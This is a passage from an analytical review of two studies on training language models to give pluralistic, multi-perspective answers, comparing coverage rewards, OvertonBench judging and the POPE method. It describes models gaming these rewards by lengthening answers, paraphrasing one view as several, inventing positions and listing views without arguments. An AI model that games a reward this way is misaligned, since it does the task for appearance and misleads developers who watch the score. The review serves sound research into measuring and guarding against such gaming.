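| Y plus five invented viewpoints | 1.00 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Z | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

The reward ranks X, Y and Z sensibly. But a model can drop one viewpoint in five, probably whichever is hardest to produce, or invent five more without lowering its reward.

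Fu and colleagues tested the results with a separate model that estimates how likely an answer is to entail each reference perspective. The table gives the average score out of 100. The "prompted" column gives scores for a model that had no special training and was prompted to give multiple perspectives.

| Model | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 24.1 | 43.9 |
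| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 27.2 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 21.2 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 27.3 | – |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | 34.0 | – |
| Modular Pluralism | 39.2 | – |

Modular Pluralism combines comments from six models, each trained on a different community's writing. In this comparison, Qwen3 14B summarised the comments. The best model trained on the diversity scores beat Modular Pluralism by 19% and GPT-OSS, a model nearly seven times its size, by 37%.

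These gains are large, but the comparison favours the trained models. Their training used thousands of examples from the same collection as the test, so they had learned what kinds of values, rights and duties it tends to list. The prompt for the untrained models suggested "historical, technical, ethical, social, economic, and future-oriented viewpoints". An answer about the history and technology of a problem could be quite varied and still entail few of the duties on the list.

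The lead over Modular Pluralism also depends on which model judges entailment. With one alternative, on situations with ten reference perspectives, Modular Pluralism scored 26.0 and the three trained models scored 24.0, 25.8 and 27.1. The trained models outscored their untrained versions with every entailment model, and also when the researchers translated the prompts into Chinese. So the training clearly taught small models to produce more of the perspectives in this collection, but these results are weaker evidence that the models would cover the views people hold on a public question such as the road charge.

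### Changing the judge's prompt

OvertonBench is a better test of that, because its viewpoints come from people's votes. Fu and colleagues ran their models on its 60 questions with a language model as the judge. They used their modified prompt because they think the original often favours an answer that takes a single stance. The modified prompt has the judge score whether at least one clear perspective in the answer matches the user's, rather than whether the whole answer does. An answer gets a 4 if the matching perspective is prominent enough and a 3 if it is "diluted, buried, or not central".

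Changing the judge's prompt can change coverage a great deal, even when the answer stays the same. If the judge gave Y a 3 on behalf of every resident, Y's coverage would be 0. If the new prompt raised each rating to 4, its coverage would be 1.00. Z would probably score 0.20 under both prompts.

The gains in the table above don't depend on the new prompt, because the entailment test doesn't use it. The OvertonBench results may depend on it heavily. The new prompt should help a model that lists many perspectives more than one that takes sides, so it probably favours the trained models. Fu and colleagues don't report scores under the original prompt, so we can't tell how much of any lead would remain. We also can't compare the new scores with the human scores from Poole-Dayan and colleagues, which are based on the original question.

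The new prompt is still defensible, because asking whether an answer includes a view is closer to the definition of Overton pluralism than asking whether the entire answer represents somebody. But the new judge is given only what the user wrote, not how the user rated other answers, and Gemini was much less accurate with so little information. A convincing test would require scoring every model under both prompts and asking a sample of people the new question.

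### Balancing usefulness against diversity

Coverage rewards what one answer contains, while Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Pluralistic Off-policy Evaluation and Alignment*, reward a model for spreading its answers out. They compare this to the way recommenders balance popular items against rarely seen ones. Their method, POPE, learns from existing answers that people have voted on, such as film reviews.

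Recommender researchers often have records of how people reacted to an old system and want to know how a new one would do. *Inverse propensity scoring* estimates this by reweighting the records. If the new system is twice as likely as the old one to give a certain answer, each vote for that answer counts double. POPE averages the following over all questions:

Σ (π / π₀) × (η − ln π)

The sum covers the recorded answers to one question. For each answer, π is the probability that the new model would give it, π₀ is the probability that the source of the records would, and η is people's feedback on it. The first term, η, rewards answers that people found useful. The second, −ln π, is larger for answers the model rarely gives, and its weighted average estimates the entropy of the model's answers. Since a long text is usually less probable than a short one, POPE uses the average probability per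 token.

The records are somewhat like a recommender's fixed pool. Training rewards the model only for answers already in them, so it can't gain directly by inventing a position.

However, entropy counts different texts rather than different viewpoints, and its importance depends on the scale of the feedback. The table gives the exact value that POPE estimates for four imaginary models. It uses ordinary probabilities and assumes that residents vote for any answer that argues for their viewpoint.

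| Imaginary model | Feedback as a share of residents | Feedback as votes per 100 residents |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same answer for V1 | 0.40 | 40.0 |
| Picks a viewpoint at random in the residents' proportions | 1.68 | 29.9 |
| Picks a viewpoint at random with equal chances | 1.81 | 21.6 |
| Always argues for V1, in six equally likely wordings | 2.19 | 41.8 |

The last model scores highest on both scales even though it argues only for V1. The order of the other three reverses when the feedback changes from shares to votes. If each viewpoint had a single wording, the highest-scoring model on the first scale would give V1 to V5 about 24, 22, 19, 18 and 17% of its answers, and the highest-scoring model on the second would give V1 more than 99.9%. Neither distribution is close to that of the residents' opinions. Huang and colleagues describe the usefulness term as bringing the model's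 answers into line with the distribution of human feedback, but by itself it rewards giving the most popular answer every time.

The experiments trained four models with one to four billion parameters and compared POPE with two standard methods. One imitates the answer with the most votes, and the other, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), learns from the highest- and lowest-rated answers. In the first test, GPT-4o wrote five reference answers to each of 500 requests to describe something. A reference counted as covered if at least one of the model's answers had an embedding similarity to it above 0.8. Coverage was 0.55 with POPE, 0.50 without further training, 0.47 with DPO and 0.45 with imitation.

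But the five references differed in style: academic, casual, bullet points, poetic and humorous. A model could cover all of them by saying the same thing in five styles. The study's "distributional alignment" score has a similar problem, because it is highest when a model's answers resemble every reference equally. It doesn't compare the answers with how often people hold each view.

The other tests used reviews of films, music and video games. For Phi-3.5 on music, helpfulness (similarity to reviews that people found helpful) rose from 38.9 to 41.5, relevance to the product rose from 73.2 to 78.6, and a measure of varied wording rose from 39.8 to 46.9. For Llama 3 on Amazon film reviews, helpfulness fell from 29.2 to 25.5 and relevance fell from 57.7 to 48.4, although the study's text describes both as increases. POPE's own estimate of the model's value, the score used in training, still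 rose from 0.357 to 0.401, so a developer who watched only that score would have thought the model was improving.

### Raising the score without more pluralism

Both studies guard against some ways of gaming a score and leave others open.

| How the score can rise | Check | Fu and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answers | Length limits, or comparison at equal length | Reported lengths, but set no practical limit | Adjusted probabilities for length, but not coverage |
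| Paraphrases that count as separate views | Deduplication | Uniqueness reward and one-to-one matching | None |
| Invented positions | Validity | None | None |
| Lists of views without arguments | Ratings by people who hold the views | A language model graded quality, and people checked some of its grades | A language model compared sets of answers |

Fu and colleagues saw models hack the reward by writing longer answers. When they removed the uniqueness reward, answers kept getting longer after about 20 training steps, whereas with it the length levelled off. The extra text didn't improve the test score, which was 53.9 without the uniqueness reward and 54.6 with it on situations with five reference perspectives. The finished models' answers averaged 314 to 349 tokens, compared with 897 for GPT-OSS, so length doesn't explain their lead. These token counts exclude the list of core perspectives,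 though, which is the part that earned the reward.

*Paraphrases.* Removing one-to-one matching lowered the score on situations with five perspectives from 54.6 to 39.4. Increasing the weight on uniqueness from a fifth of the coverage reward to a third raised the uniqueness score by less than one point, but lowered the test score to 48.8.

Some repetition also remained. In one sample answer, about stealing from a corrupt government to repay the people it robbed, the model listed 13 perspectives. Four of them, headed the rule of law, the right to property, the duty not to steal and the duty to uphold the law, say little more than that theft is wrong or illegal. The summary also left out the list's perspective on equality, so a developer should score the text that users will read.

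*Invented positions.* Neither study measured validity, and a model can invent things even after training on real answers. Huang and colleagues present a POPE-trained model's review of a *SpongeBob SquarePants* box set as more complete than competing reviews, but the review describes a feature film as one of the episodes.

Multiplying the coverage reward by validity would cut the reward for Y with five invented viewpoints from 1.5 to 0.75, below X's 1.2. But the model could also learn to leave out real viewpoints missing from the reference set, and Wu and Bodhwani warn that no training method can recover options that researchers never collected. It would be safer to have people review common unmatched viewpoints during training and add the genuine ones to the reference set.

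A coverage reward encourages models to list views without arguing for them, because a second sentence explaining a viewpoint doesn't raise the score. Another sample answer, on whether to play video games when there is no work to do, gives about one sentence to each of ten perspectives. Fu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade answers for qualities such as depth and clarity, and the trained Llama model averaged 4.73 out of 5, compared with 4.10 when it was only prompted. This suggests that training didn't make the answers worse overall, but a grade for the whole answer can't show whether it makes a good case for each viewpoint. A single sentence that named all five road-charge viewpoints without giving reasons would be short, valid and free of repetition, but the people who hold those viewpoints would be the most likely to mark it down.
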